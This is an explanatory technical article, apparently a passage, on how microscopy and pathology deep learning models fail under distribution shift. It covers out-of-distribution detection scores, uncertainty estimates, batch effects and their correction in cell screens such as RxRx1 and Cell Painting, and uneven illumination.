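# Detecting out-of-distribution failures and hallucinated outputs in bioimaging models

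## How microscopy models meet images unlike their training data

Deep learning models now do much of the routine work on microscope images in biology and pathology. They classify cells, outline nuclei, reduce noise and predict how a tissue would look under a stain that hasn't been applied. Each model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which developers set using training images, usually paired with the answers they want. Problems arise when a laboratory runs the network on images that differ from the training images, for example because the dye came from a new lot or the sample contains a type of cell that the training images lacked. The network still returns an answer in the usual form, often with the usual apparent confidence.

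A *distribution shift* is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. A distribution is the range of images a source produces and how often it produces each kind. The shift is technical if it comes from sample preparation or imaging, and biological if it comes from the cells. An image is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training images, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it doesn't. OOD detection means trying to recognise OOD images automatically, usually by giving each image a score and flagging those on the wrong side of a threshold.

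### Four jobs and their errors

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "dividing" or "resting". It errs by picking a wrong label, which is unavoidable when the right label is not on the list.

Segmentation marks which pixels belong to which cell or nucleus, so that software can count and measure the objects. A segmentation network can miss a cell, label debris as a cell or merge two neighbouring cells, and the mistake then affects every later measurement. In *The Emerging Issues in Bioimaging AI Publications and Research*, their report on a January 2024 seminar, Chen, Jug and colleagues mention a study of mitochondria (the compartments that supply a cell's energy) in which badly validated segmentations led to wrong biological conclusions.

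A restoration network takes a noisy or blurred image and produces a cleaner or sharper one. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Image Restoration in Fluorescence Microscopy*, describe a network that converts ordinary confocal images into sharper ones like those from a STED super-resolution microscope. The network failed to resolve some microtubules, the thin filaments of the cell's skeleton, that were visible in the real STED image, and it put nuclear pores in slightly different places. *Applications, Promises, and Pitfalls of Deep Learning for Fluorescence Image Reconstruction* (2019) had already raised the questions of whether such networks can reveal structures absent from their training data and how dangerous it is to infer detail that the data do not support.

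Virtual staining departs further from the measurement, with a network predicting how unstained cells or tissue would look if stained. When the target is a fluorescence image, this is usually called in silico labelling. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh et al., 2024) shows predicted images in the standard pink and purple pathology stain where some tissue features have faded or turned into others. Some of these images look plausible, and only a comparison with the real stained tissue reveals the errors.

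False structure of this kind is a *hallucination*: content in a model's output image that is not in the sample, or real content that the model removes or replaces. Oh and colleagues define the word more loosely, as any divergence between the predicted and true images under a chosen similarity measure. Their definition makes hallucination easy to quantify, but it also counts some differences in colour or brightness that no biologist would call a false structure.

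### One image from dish to network

Take a dish of cultured cells. A technician adds a drug to it, fixes the cells and applies a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA. A lamp excites the dye, the objective lens collects the light, a camera counts the photons, and the resulting file goes to the network. Li, Zhu and colleagues write the optical part of this chain as

$$i = o \otimes f(\phi) + n .$$

Here $i$ is the recorded image, $o$ is the true pattern of light in the sample, and $n$ is noise. The function $f$ is the blur the microscope produces from a single point of light, $\phi$ represents optical distortions that alter this blur, and $\otimes$ is convolution, which applies the blur at every point. Microscopists call this description a *forward model*.

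Biological shifts, such as a new cell type, a drug that shrinks the nucleus, or a rare state like a dying cell, change $o$ by changing where the light comes from. Differences in staining also change $o$. A weak dye lot and a real loss of DNA both make nuclei dimmer, and no term in the equation separates the two causes. Probably the most important fact about shifts in microscopy is that technical and biological causes can alter the same pixels in the same direction.

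Focus affects $f$, since an out-of-focus sample has a wider blur. The lamp's brightness affects both the signal and the noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives 400 on average has a typical fluctuation of $\sqrt{400} = 20$, or 5%. If the lamp fades to a quarter of its strength, the average falls to 100 and the typical fluctuation to 10, which is 10% of the signal. Multiplying the image by four in software restores the brightness but leaves the image twice as grainy as the training images. In pathology, a slide scanner replaces the microscope and camera, and two scanners with different optics and colour processing produce different images of the same slide.

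A *batch effect* is a systematic difference between experimental runs, plates, laboratories or scanners that is unrelated to the biology under study. Chen and colleagues give the examples of variation between batches of dye and slight differences in cell shape between positions in a colony. The boundary between technical and biological variation is not always sharp, since cells in different parts of a colony really do differ, but in a way the experimenter is not studying.

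Machine-learning papers classify these shifts differently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, from semantic shifts, which introduce classes absent from the training data. A new scanner causes a covariate shift. A biological shift can be either kind. A drug that makes dividing cells swell causes a covariate shift, because "dividing cell" is still the correct label, but a cell type missing from the model's list of classes is a semantic shift, because none of the available labels is correct.

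### Why training leaves unfamiliar images unconstrained

Training adjusts a network's parameters to minimize its average error on the training images, and that average doesn't include any other kind of image. Suppose every dividing cell in a training set came from a brightly lit plate. A network that detects condensed chromosomes and one that merely detects brightness would then do equally well, and training would not favor the one the biologist wants. The two would give different results on a dim plate. Machine learning researchers use the term *underspecification* when many different networks fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other data. For example, Li, Zhu and colleagues report that copies of CARE, a widely used restoration network, gave obviously dissimilar results on images of fly wings.

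Models can make errors even on in-distribution images, because blur and noise can leave several realistic samples compatible with one recording (the *feasible set*). Outside the training distribution, even their average accuracy is no longer guaranteed.

Classifiers have a further handicap because their last step, the softmax function, converts raw class scores into probabilities that must add up to 1, so some class always gets the largest share. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The probability it gave the most probable digit averaged 91%.

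### Three scores for unusual images

Most detectors compute their score from quantities the network already produces. An invented classifier that separates resting from dividing cells can illustrate three common scores. It represents each cell by two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, called the cell's *embedding*; real embeddings have hundreds of entries. In the training set, four resting cells have embeddings $(1, \pm 0.5)$ and $(3, \pm 0.5)$, and four dividing cells have embeddings $(-1, \pm 0.5)$ and $(-3, \pm 0.5)$. The last layer uses only $z_1$, giving "resting" a raw score of $2z_1$ and "dividing" a raw score of $-2z_1$. The classifier is then given two new cells. P, an ordinary cell, has embedding $(0.6, 0)$, and Q, which resembles nothing in the training set, has embedding $(2, 3)$.

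The *highest softmax probability*, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is

$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

where $\ell_c$ is the raw score for class $c$. A low value counts as suspicious. P has raw scores 1.2 and −1.2 and gets 0.917. Q has 4 and −4 and gets 0.9997, so the strange cell looks like the safer one.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class, in units of the spread the training data show in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. In squared form the distance is

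$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

In the example, the resting cells have mean $(2, 0)$, with variance 1 along the first direction and 0.25 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance is $1.4^2/1 = 1.96$ for P and $3^2/0.25 = 36$ for Q, compared with 2 for every training cell. Q is only about twice as far from the mean as P in ordinary distance, but it stands out because it departs in a direction where the training cells vary less.

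The *distance to the k-th nearest training embedding* makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each embedding to length 1, giving $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and compute

$$r_k(x) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest training embedding. With $k = 2$, P gets 0.16 and Q gets 0.80.

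| Score | Suspicious when | Cell P (ordinary) | Cell Q (strange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | low | 0.917 | 0.9997 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | high | 1.96 | 36 |
| Distance to 2nd nearest neighbour | high | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The threshold normally comes from in-distribution data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one method, which computes the nearest-neighbour distance for every image in a reference set, sorts the distances, and uses the one at the chosen rank as the threshold. With 1,000 reference images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.

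On standard photograph collections, distance-based detectors often do better than softmax, but not reliably. Sun and colleagues tested softmax, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance on one classifier, setting each threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution photographs. Averaged over five OOD collections, softmax wrongly accepted 58% of the photographs, Mahalanobis 38% and nearest neighbours 29%. But the Mahalanobis rate ranged from 6% on iSUN to 84% on Places365, so a detector's success on one kind of shift is poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

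Lee and colleagues also found that early layers, which respond to edges and texture, often gave better detection than the final one. The same may be true for technical shifts in microscopy, because focus and noise are low-level properties of an image.

No distance formula can recover information the network has discarded. If we delete the second number from the toy embedding, Q falls exactly on the mean of the resting cells. Li, Lu and colleagues produced this failure with real photographs by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings fell among those of the cats, and detection was barely better than chance.

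### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose three bad images have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good ones have 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad image has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one bad and one good image, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1; the dog detector above scored 0.537.

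A softmax value can be a bad estimate of the chance that an answer is right and still give a high AUROC, which depends only on how the images are ranked. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. Its right answers tended to score even higher, so the AUROC for finding errors was 0.93.

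When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it flags few of the good images. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images are bad, a detector that catches 80 of them and flags 5% of the good ones raises 575 alarms, of which 495 are false.

In *abstention*, the laboratory uses the detector's ranking to withhold the outputs rated least reliable. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 cells in 100. If the 20 cells rated least reliable include 8 of the errors, the remaining 80 contain 2, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%. Withholding 20 cells at random would leave it at about 10%. Coverage is the share of outputs kept, here 80%. Averaging the error rates over every possible threshold gives a score that depends on both the model's accuracy and the detector's quality. Restored or virtually stained images are scored by their similarity to the true image instead of as right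 or wrong.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

So far, "bad case" has meant either an unusual input or a wrong output. A detector may be designed to flag either one, and Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated these as separate problems. A slide from a new scanner may be plainly unusual even though the network counts its nuclei correctly, while two overlapping nuclei in an ordinary image may be segmented as one. For virtual staining, Oh and colleagues conclude that OOD status is neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination.

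Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that many papers present methods for catching a classifier's errors but test only whether those methods recognise foreign images. In such a test, a detector scores well for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier gets it wrong. Someone must also decide how much drift in staining or brightness makes an image foreign, which is close to arbitrary when the shift is gradual. When Jaeger and colleagues scored a wide range of methods on actual classification errors, under many kinds of shift, the plain softmax probability came out best overall, whereas Sun and colleagues had found it the weakest of the three scores above. The two studies used different images and compared different sets of methods, so their results are not directly comparable, but the reversal would make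 sense if some methods are better at recognising foreign images and others at catching errors.

Whether an output is wrong also depends on its purpose. Chen and colleagues note that a denoising model may be reliable enough for counting nuclei but not for measuring their shape. Checking whether the input resembles the training data has the practical advantage of needing no ground truth. For a new drug or cell type, a laboratory may have no stained reference image to check the output against, and a warning about the input is then the best it can get.

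### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A model can be unsure because the image is ambiguous or because the model has not learned enough. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularised the terms for these two cases in computer vision. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, as when a nucleus is so blurred that two experts disagree about it. More data of the same kind does not reduce it, so the laboratory needs a different measurement, perhaps a second stain. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that extra measured features can shrink uncertainty that otherwise looks irreducible. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, as when a cell type is absent from the training set. Enough data removes it, so more training images help with the new cell type.

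A common way to estimate the two is to train several copies of a network and compare their answers; the amount by which they differ is the *ensemble disagreement*. Write $p_m$ for the class probabilities from copy $m$ of $M$, $\bar p$ for their average, and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(H[\bar p]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]\Big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

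Suppose two copies of the model both give "dividing" a probability of 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because both copies give the same 50% probability. If one copy gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes from the difference between the two predictions.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that with finite training data, the formula's epistemic and aleatoric terms only estimate how much uncertainty more data would and would not resolve, and that these estimates can be far off. They also criticise Kendall and Gal's claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not, a pattern that would be very useful for OOD detection. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites further work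 that doubts whether the two separate cleanly in large networks.

In microscopy, the practical danger is that copies of a model trained on the same images can all miss the same feature. If every copy of the toy classifier does not use $z_2$, they will all classify cell Q as "resting" with near certainty, and the ensemble disagreement will be almost zero.

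## Batch effects in cell screens: RxRx1 and Cell Painting

In a cell screen, a laboratory applies hundreds or thousands of treatments to cells in separate wells and compares images of the wells to find out what each treatment does. Cell Painting, the most common assay of this kind, uses six dyes to label compartments such as the nucleus, the mitochondria and the cytoskeleton. A large screen doesn't fit into one experimental run, so the laboratory spreads the wells over several batches. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) lists lamp intensity, dye concentration and cell seeding density among the factors that vary between batches, even within one laboratory. Any of these can change an image as much as a mild treatment does.

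### The same experiment 51 times

RxRx1, a public image collection from 2019, lets researchers measure how much batch effects reduce a model's accuracy. It contains images from the same experiment repeated in 51 batches. The treatments are siRNAs, short RNA molecules that each reduce the activity of a chosen gene. Each batch tests 1,108 of them across four plates of 308 wells, and every plate also has 30 control siRNAs and one untreated well. Each well was imaged twice in six colour channels, for a total of 125,510 images. Each batch uses only one cell type: 24 batches use HUVEC cells (from blood vessels), 11 use RPE (retina), 11 use HepG2 (liver cancer) and 5 use U2OS (bone cancer). Given an image, a classifier has to name one of 1,139 treatments, counting "none" as a treatment, so random guessing is right less than 0.1% of the time.

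RxRx1-WILDS is a harder version of RxRx1 from WILDS, a set of benchmarks for distribution shift. It keeps three of the six channels and uses 33 batches for training, four for validation (one per cell type) and 14 for testing on unseen batches. Another test, on seen batches, uses the second image of each training well. Because the network trained on those same wells, the difference between the two test scores includes anything it learned about individual wells as well as the batch effect.

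In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network (ResNet-50) on these data and reported its accuracy by cell type. The batch counts below are calculated from their image counts.

| Cell type | Training batches | Accuracy, seen batches | Accuracy, one unseen validation batch | Accuracy, unseen test batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUVEC | 16 | 50.3% | 36.9% | 40.0% (7 batches) |
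| HepG2 | 7 | 25.4% | 21.0% | 22.6% (3 batches) |
| RPE | 7 | 23.9% | 16.4% | 21.3% (3 batches) |
| U2OS | 3 | 17.0% | 2.3% | 9.0% (1 batch) |

Accuracy falls in every row. The network does best on the cell type with the most training batches and worst on the one with the fewest, which suggests that training on more varied batches helps, although the cell types may also differ in how visibly they respond. The two unseen U2OS batches repeat the same experiment, yet the network was four times as accurate on one as on the other, so a good result on one new batch is weak evidence of how well the network will do on the next.

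Overall scores on WILDS have risen since the benchmark appeared. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier results alongside its own. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s.

| Method | Uses statistics of the new batch | Seen batches | Unseen batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original WILDS baseline | no | 35.9% | 29.9% |
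| Ordinary training with CutMix | no | 47.4% | 38.4% |
| IID representation learning | no | 49.9% | 39.2% |
| ABRA (2026) | no | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| AdaBN, as run in 2026 | yes | 42.5% | 40.4% |

CutMix, a general technique unrelated to batches, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. The entry that used it already achieved most of the improvement. Several methods designed for distribution shift did worse than ordinary training, including invariant risk minimization, which scored 8.2% on unseen batches.

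ABRA (adversarial batch representation augmentation), the method of Tong and colleagues, simulates difficult batches during training. Batch effects shift the mean and spread of a network's intermediate features, so ABRA adds random shifts to both. Training alternates between two steps. One step holds the network fixed and adjusts the typical size of the shifts to maximize the network's errors. The other trains the network to classify both the original and the shifted features, with a penalty if the two predictions disagree. The trained network runs without the shifts and needs no information about the new batch.

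Tong and colleagues report that ABRA beats ordinary training by 10.9 percentage points on unseen batches, but their ordinary-training baseline reached only 28.7%, even though their recipe included CutMix. Compared with the 38.4% in the table, ABRA's gain is 1.2 points. The gap between seen and unseen batches has also widened, from 6 points for the original baseline to about 12 for ABRA, because accuracy on seen batches has risen faster. AdaBN, which adjusts the network to each new batch, has a gap of only 2 points.

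Scores on unseen batches are much higher on the full six-channel RxRx1 than on the WILDS version. Ordinary training gets 70.3%, ABRA 74.6%, AdaBN 86.0% and the two methods together 87.0%. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the three channels missing from WILDS. On WILDS, combining the two methods gave 39.3%, slightly worse than either alone. Tong and colleagues first attribute this to a severe shift in the WILDS data, but they later measured a smaller shift there than in full RxRx1, so the reason remains unclear.

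### How a network learns the batch

The simplest failure comes from bad experimental design. Suppose a laboratory images 500 treated and 500 untreated wells over two days, with 450 treated and 50 untreated wells on Tuesday and the reverse on Thursday. The microscope lamp is brighter on Tuesday. The treatment makes cells rounder, but roundness varies, so a rule based on it alone would classify 80% of wells correctly. Labeling every bright well as treated and every dim well as untreated would be correct for 90%, so a model trained on these images could score higher by learning brightness instead of roundness.

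Each training step changes the network's parameters to reduce the average error. Brightness is a cleaner signal than roundness, so the parameters that respond to it grow quickly. Once they have removed most of the error, further training does little to refine the response to roundness. If the laboratory tests the network on other images from the same two days, brightness still predicts treatment and the network appears about 90% accurate. On a new day with a dim lamp and equal numbers of treated and untreated wells, a network that relies on brightness classifies every well as untreated and is right half the time.

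RxRx1 rules out this shortcut because every batch contains every treatment, so knowing the batch doesn't help identify the treatment. Networks still lose accuracy on new batches because they learn fixed cut-offs that suit the training batches. For example, a network might give untreated cells a score of 0 and treated cells a score of 4, and classify anything above 2 as treated. If a stronger dye in a new batch adds 3 to every score, untreated cells score 3 and treated cells 7. The network then classifies them all as treated, even though the treatment still adds 4.

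### Correcting each batch by its own average

The simplest remedy is to subtract each batch's mean score from the scores of its cells. If half the cells in every batch are treated, the mean is 2 in the training batches and 5 in the new one. After subtraction, untreated cells score −2 and treated cells +2 in both, so a cut-off at 0 separates them.

AdaBN (adaptive batch normalisation) does this inside the network, to each channel of its intermediate features:

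$$\hat x = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}+\beta .$$

Here $x$ is a feature value, $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over a group of images from plate $b$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers the network learned in training. Many networks already contain this step, but after training they normally use the mean and standard deviation from the training data. AdaBN recalculates them from the new plate. In the version Tong and colleagues describe, each group of training images also comes from a single plate, so the network learns from features with much of the difference between plates already removed.

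The method needs enough images to estimate a mean. When Tong and colleagues ran it on groups of eight images, accuracy dropped sharply and varied a lot from run to run. A laboratory therefore has to collect many images from a plate before it can trust the first prediction.

Centring also requires every batch to contain a similar mix of treatments. Using the same score as before, suppose a batch has no technical shift and every cell in it is treated. The cells all score 4, so the batch mean is 4 and centring moves them to 0, the score that untreated cells had before correction. A batch of only untreated cells also ends up at 0, so the correction erases the whole effect of the treatment. Less extreme imbalances still distort the scores. If three quarters of the cells are treated, the mean is 3 and the treated cells end up at +1, half as far from the cut-off as the +2 they would have in a batch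 where half the cells are treated.

RxRx1 suits AdaBN unusually well because each batch repeats the same treatments and each plate holds hundreds of them. Other screens are less balanced. *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning* (Abdelmoula, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59,145 compounds from one laboratory's Cell Painting data, and 98% of them appeared in only one batch. Centring can still be safe there if most compounds do little, since the plate's average then stays close to that of untreated cells. It becomes dangerous on a follow-up plate filled with the most active compounds from the first round. AdaBN's 86% on RxRx1 is probably a poor guide to how well it would work on such a plate.

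### Using control wells, and matching like with like

Negative controls, wells with no active treatment, can avoid this problem. If the all-treated batch above also has a few control wells, the laboratory can subtract the controls' mean of 0, leaving the treated cells at 4. In the batch with the stronger dye, the controls score 3, so subtracting 3 removes the shift caused by the dye.

How well this works depends on how accurately the laboratory measures the controls. If individual wells vary with a standard deviation of 2, a single control well is typically off by 2, which is half the treatment effect, while the mean of nine wells is typically off by about 0.7. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (Serrano, Peters and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least nine control replicates, but RxRx1 has one untreated well per plate.

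*Sphering* uses the controls to learn which directions in the embedding space are technical. Pool the control wells from all batches, and let $\mu_0$ be their mean embedding and $\Sigma_0$ their covariance matrix. Sphering replaces every embedding $z$ with

$$z' = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}\,(z-\mu_0).$$

Because the controls are all untreated, sphering attributes any variation among them to technical causes and shrinks the directions in which they vary most. Suppose the controls have a standard deviation of 5 in brightness and 0.5 in texture, and a drug changes each by 2. After sphering, the brightness change is 0.4 and the texture change is 4. A drug whose only real effect is on brightness would therefore look almost the same as the controls. The squared length of $z'$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the controls, the score from the first section.

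*Harmony*, which came from gene-expression research, is designed to compare similar wells across batches. It sorts the wells into overlapping clusters, favouring clusters that contain wells from many batches. Within each cluster, it calculates how far each batch's average lies from the cluster's centre and moves the wells to reduce the difference. It then repeats both steps.

Harmony's advantage over plain centring shows when batches contain different mixtures of cells. Suppose batch A has 90 untreated cells at 0 and 10 treated cells at 4, while batch B, which has a technical shift of 3, has 50 untreated cells at 3 and 50 treated cells at 7. Centring puts A's treated cells at 3.6 and B's at 2. If Harmony groups untreated cells with untreated and treated with treated, it finds a difference of 3 in both clusters and can align the batches correctly. But B's untreated cells are closer to A's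 treated cells than to A's untreated ones, so Harmony could easily match the wrong groups using this score alone. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which usually makes the right match easier to find. However, a cell state that occurs in only one batch has no right match, and because Harmony favours clusters that mix batches, it is harder to keep that state separate.

Arevalo and colleagues compared seven correction methods on data from the JUMP Cell Painting Consortium, a group of companies and research institutes that pooled images from twelve laboratories. They used four measures of how well a method removed batch differences and six of how well it preserved biology, because a method can score perfectly on the first kind by erasing the biological signal along with the batch differences. On 13 batches from one laboratory, all seven methods performed about equally well. On data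 from three laboratories, the uncorrected profiles clustered by laboratory. Sphering did not help there, while Harmony and Scanorama did best on both kinds of measure.

Their biological measures check whether wells with the same compound still resemble each other after correction. This requires replicates, preferably in several batches. If a compound has only one well, these measures cannot detect whether the correction erased its effect.

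Harmony also has to reprocess the whole dataset whenever a new batch arrives, which can change results the laboratory has already reported. Arevalo and colleagues say sphering avoids this requirement, whereas Abdelmoula and colleagues list it as a limitation of both methods. A laboratory can apply an old sphering matrix to a new plate, but the plate's batch effect may not lie in the directions the matrix shrinks.

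### What foundation-model embeddings contain before correction

Many groups now use embeddings from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, instead of training a classifier for each screen. Abdelmoula and colleagues trained several such models on about 1.77 million Cell Painting images of U2OS cells from seven laboratories, then applied them to RxRx1 without further training. One of the best was DINOv2, which learns to produce matching embeddings for different crops of the same image and to predict the representation of hidden patches.

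The "phenotypic activity" score measures how reliably replicates of a treatment resemble each other more than they resemble untreated wells. For each replicate, the test ranks the other replicates and the untreated wells by similarity to it. If the two other replicates rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so the average precision is 0.75. Averaging this value over replicates and treatments gives the mean average precision.

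In HepG2 cells, DINOv2's raw embeddings scored 27.64%. After three corrections (sphering, rescaling each plate by its median and spread, and Harmony), they scored 65.63%. These corrections use the plate, the batch and the identity of the control wells, but not the identity of the treatments, so the information about the treatments must already have been in the raw embeddings, hidden by larger differences between plates and batches. A search of the raw embeddings for similar wells would often have returned wells from the same batch rather than wells with the same treatment, and could have led to the conclusion that many active siRNAs did nothing.

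The increase may slightly overstate the benefit of the correction, because the sphering was fitted to the same untreated wells that replicates had to outrank. Correction also improved a test that compares treatments with each other, which doesn't have this problem.

The problem also affects methods other than neural networks. Abdelmoula and colleagues used Cell Painting data from a laboratory outside the training set to test whether wells with the same compound could be matched across batches. For compounds with at least six replicates, batch correction raised mean average precision from 12.8% to 42.0% with DINOv2, and from 0.8% to 30.2% with the hand-designed measurements of CellProfiler, a standard image-analysis program.

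DINOv2's training rewards keeping batch information, which a linear classifier can often recover from such embeddings. The model learns to match crops of the same image, which share a dye lot and a lamp as well as a treatment, so batch-specific features help. Abdelmoula and colleagues also trained a version on crops of the same treatment from different batches. On the same test, its raw embeddings scored 18.0%, compared with 12.8% for the standard version. After correction, the scores were closer, at 44.3% and 42.0%, and the team found that differences between training strategies were generally not statistically significant.

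In pathology, batch effects come from differences between hospitals, which cut, stain and scan tissue in ways that leave a recognisable signature in the image. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen et al., 2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres that tests how strongly this signature affects the embeddings of tissue-slide models. One of its measures compares how many of an image's nearest neighbours share its tissue type but not its hospital with how many share its hospital but not its tissue type. All 20 models in the study were at least somewhat sensitive to hospital differences, though to very different degrees. The danger is greatest when a disease is more common in one hospital's slides, because a diagnostic model can then use the hospital as a shortcut, just as the classifier above used Tuesday's lamp.

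### Noticing a bad batch without labels

A laboratory running a new screen doesn't know the right answer for most wells, but it can test a classifier on the control wells, whose treatments it knows. Each RxRx1 batch has 120 wells with control siRNAs. If a classifier normally identifies 80% of them but only 60% in a new batch, the drop is about five times the standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and the laboratory should check the batch before using the other results. Normal accuracy on the controls is weaker evidence that a batch is sound. In the Cell Painting data of Arevalo and colleagues, the positive controls clustered better than other compounds because the consortium had chosen them for their strong effects. A network may recognise such controls in a poor batch and still miss weak treatments.

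Serrano and colleagues also recommend some visual checks. A heatmap of the correlations between wells may show blocks that coincide with plates or dates, and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings may show a separate cluster of cells from one plate. These checks show that a batch is different, but not whether the classifier has become less accurate.

The Suitability Filter of Pouget and colleagues tests, in four steps, whether a classifier is less accurate on a new, unlabelled dataset than on a labelled test set by more than a margin $m$ chosen in advance.

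1. For each image, compute twelve numbers from the classifier's output, such as its highest softmax probability and the difference between its top two raw scores.
2. On a separate labelled set from the original source, fit a logistic regression that turns these numbers into a probability that the classifier is right.
3. Apply the regression to the test set and to the new dataset. The average probability in each is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy there.
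4. Run a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two means while allowing for different variances. The starting hypothesis is that the new accuracy is worse by more than $m$. If the test rejects it, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 40% on the test set and 39% on the new data, the margin is 3 points, and the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 2,000 images in each set, the test statistic is

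$$t=\frac{0.39+0.03-0.40}{\sqrt{0.3^2/2000+0.3^2/2000}}\approx 2.1,$$

which is above the usual threshold of about 1.65, so the filter returns "suitable". With 500 images in each set, $t$ is about 1.05 and the answer is "inconclusive", although the estimated accuracies are the same. An inconclusive result can mean a bad batch or just too few images.

On RxRx1-WILDS, with a margin of zero, the filter made the right decision in every experiment on seen batches and in 97.5% of experiments on unseen batches. It wrongly returned "suitable" for 3.1% of the unseen datasets that were worse. The AUROC was 0.997.

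These scores overstate how useful the filter would be to a screening laboratory. Pouget and colleagues split the new data by cell type and attribute the high scores to the large differences in accuracy between the resulting groups. The classifier's accuracy on all the seen-batch data, weighted by the number of images, is about 36%. Of the eight unseen groups in the first table, only the two HUVEC groups reach that level, and the other six lie between 2.3% and 22.6%. If the reference sets mix cell types in their usual proportions, a filter that only recognised HUVEC cells would do nearly as well. The design doesn't isolate the case of a familiar cell type in a bad batch, where accuracy might fall from 25% to 22%. On satellite photographs, where the differences were smaller, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, but it made some mistakes closer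 to the margin.

The filter's guarantee about false approvals depends on the regression's estimates also being accurate on the new data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the new data differ. In their satellite experiments, the regression often overestimated accuracy on shifted data. All twelve inputs come from the classifier's own output, so confident errors, like the one on cell Q in the first section, raise the estimated accuracy of a bad batch.

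They suggest labelling a small sample of the new data to measure the overestimate, then tightening the margin by that amount. If the regression is accurate on the test set but overestimates accuracy by 5 points on the new batch, a margin of 3 points becomes −2, so the new batch's estimated accuracy must be at least 2 points higher than the test set's. In a screen, the control wells could provide this sample, although, as before, they may be easier to classify than the wells of interest.

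The method also assumes that the correct labels follow the same rules in the new data and that the classes have not changed in frequency. It tests only average accuracy, so a batch can pass even if the classifier fails on one rare treatment. The t-test treats images as independent, but images of the same well share cells and images from the same plate share a stain. A thousand images from one plate therefore provide less evidence than the test assumes, and the filter may return "suitable" too readily.

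## Uneven illumination and its effect on segmentation and measurement

Uneven illumination, or *shading*, makes parts of the same image differ in brightness, whereas a batch effect makes one plate differ from another. The centre of the field of view is usually brighter than the corners, so identical cells have different measured intensities depending on where they lie. *Data-analysis strategies for image-based cell profiling* reports that intensity usually varies by 10 to 30% and that microscope users often underestimate this variation.

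### Gain and offset

Peng, Thorn and colleagues (2017), in *A BaSiC tool for background and shading correction of optical microscopy images*, write the standard model of shading as

$$I_{\text{meas}}(x) = S(x)\,I_{\text{true}}(x) + D(x),$$

where $x$ is a position in the image. The gain field $S$ describes how strongly the microscope lights and records each position. It falls towards the edges when the lamp lights the centre more strongly or the lenses collect less light from the sides, and dust or an uneven filter adds smaller patterns. Each colour channel has its own gain field because the optics treat each wavelength differently. The dark offset $D$ is what the camera records with no light at all, from its electronics and from heat.

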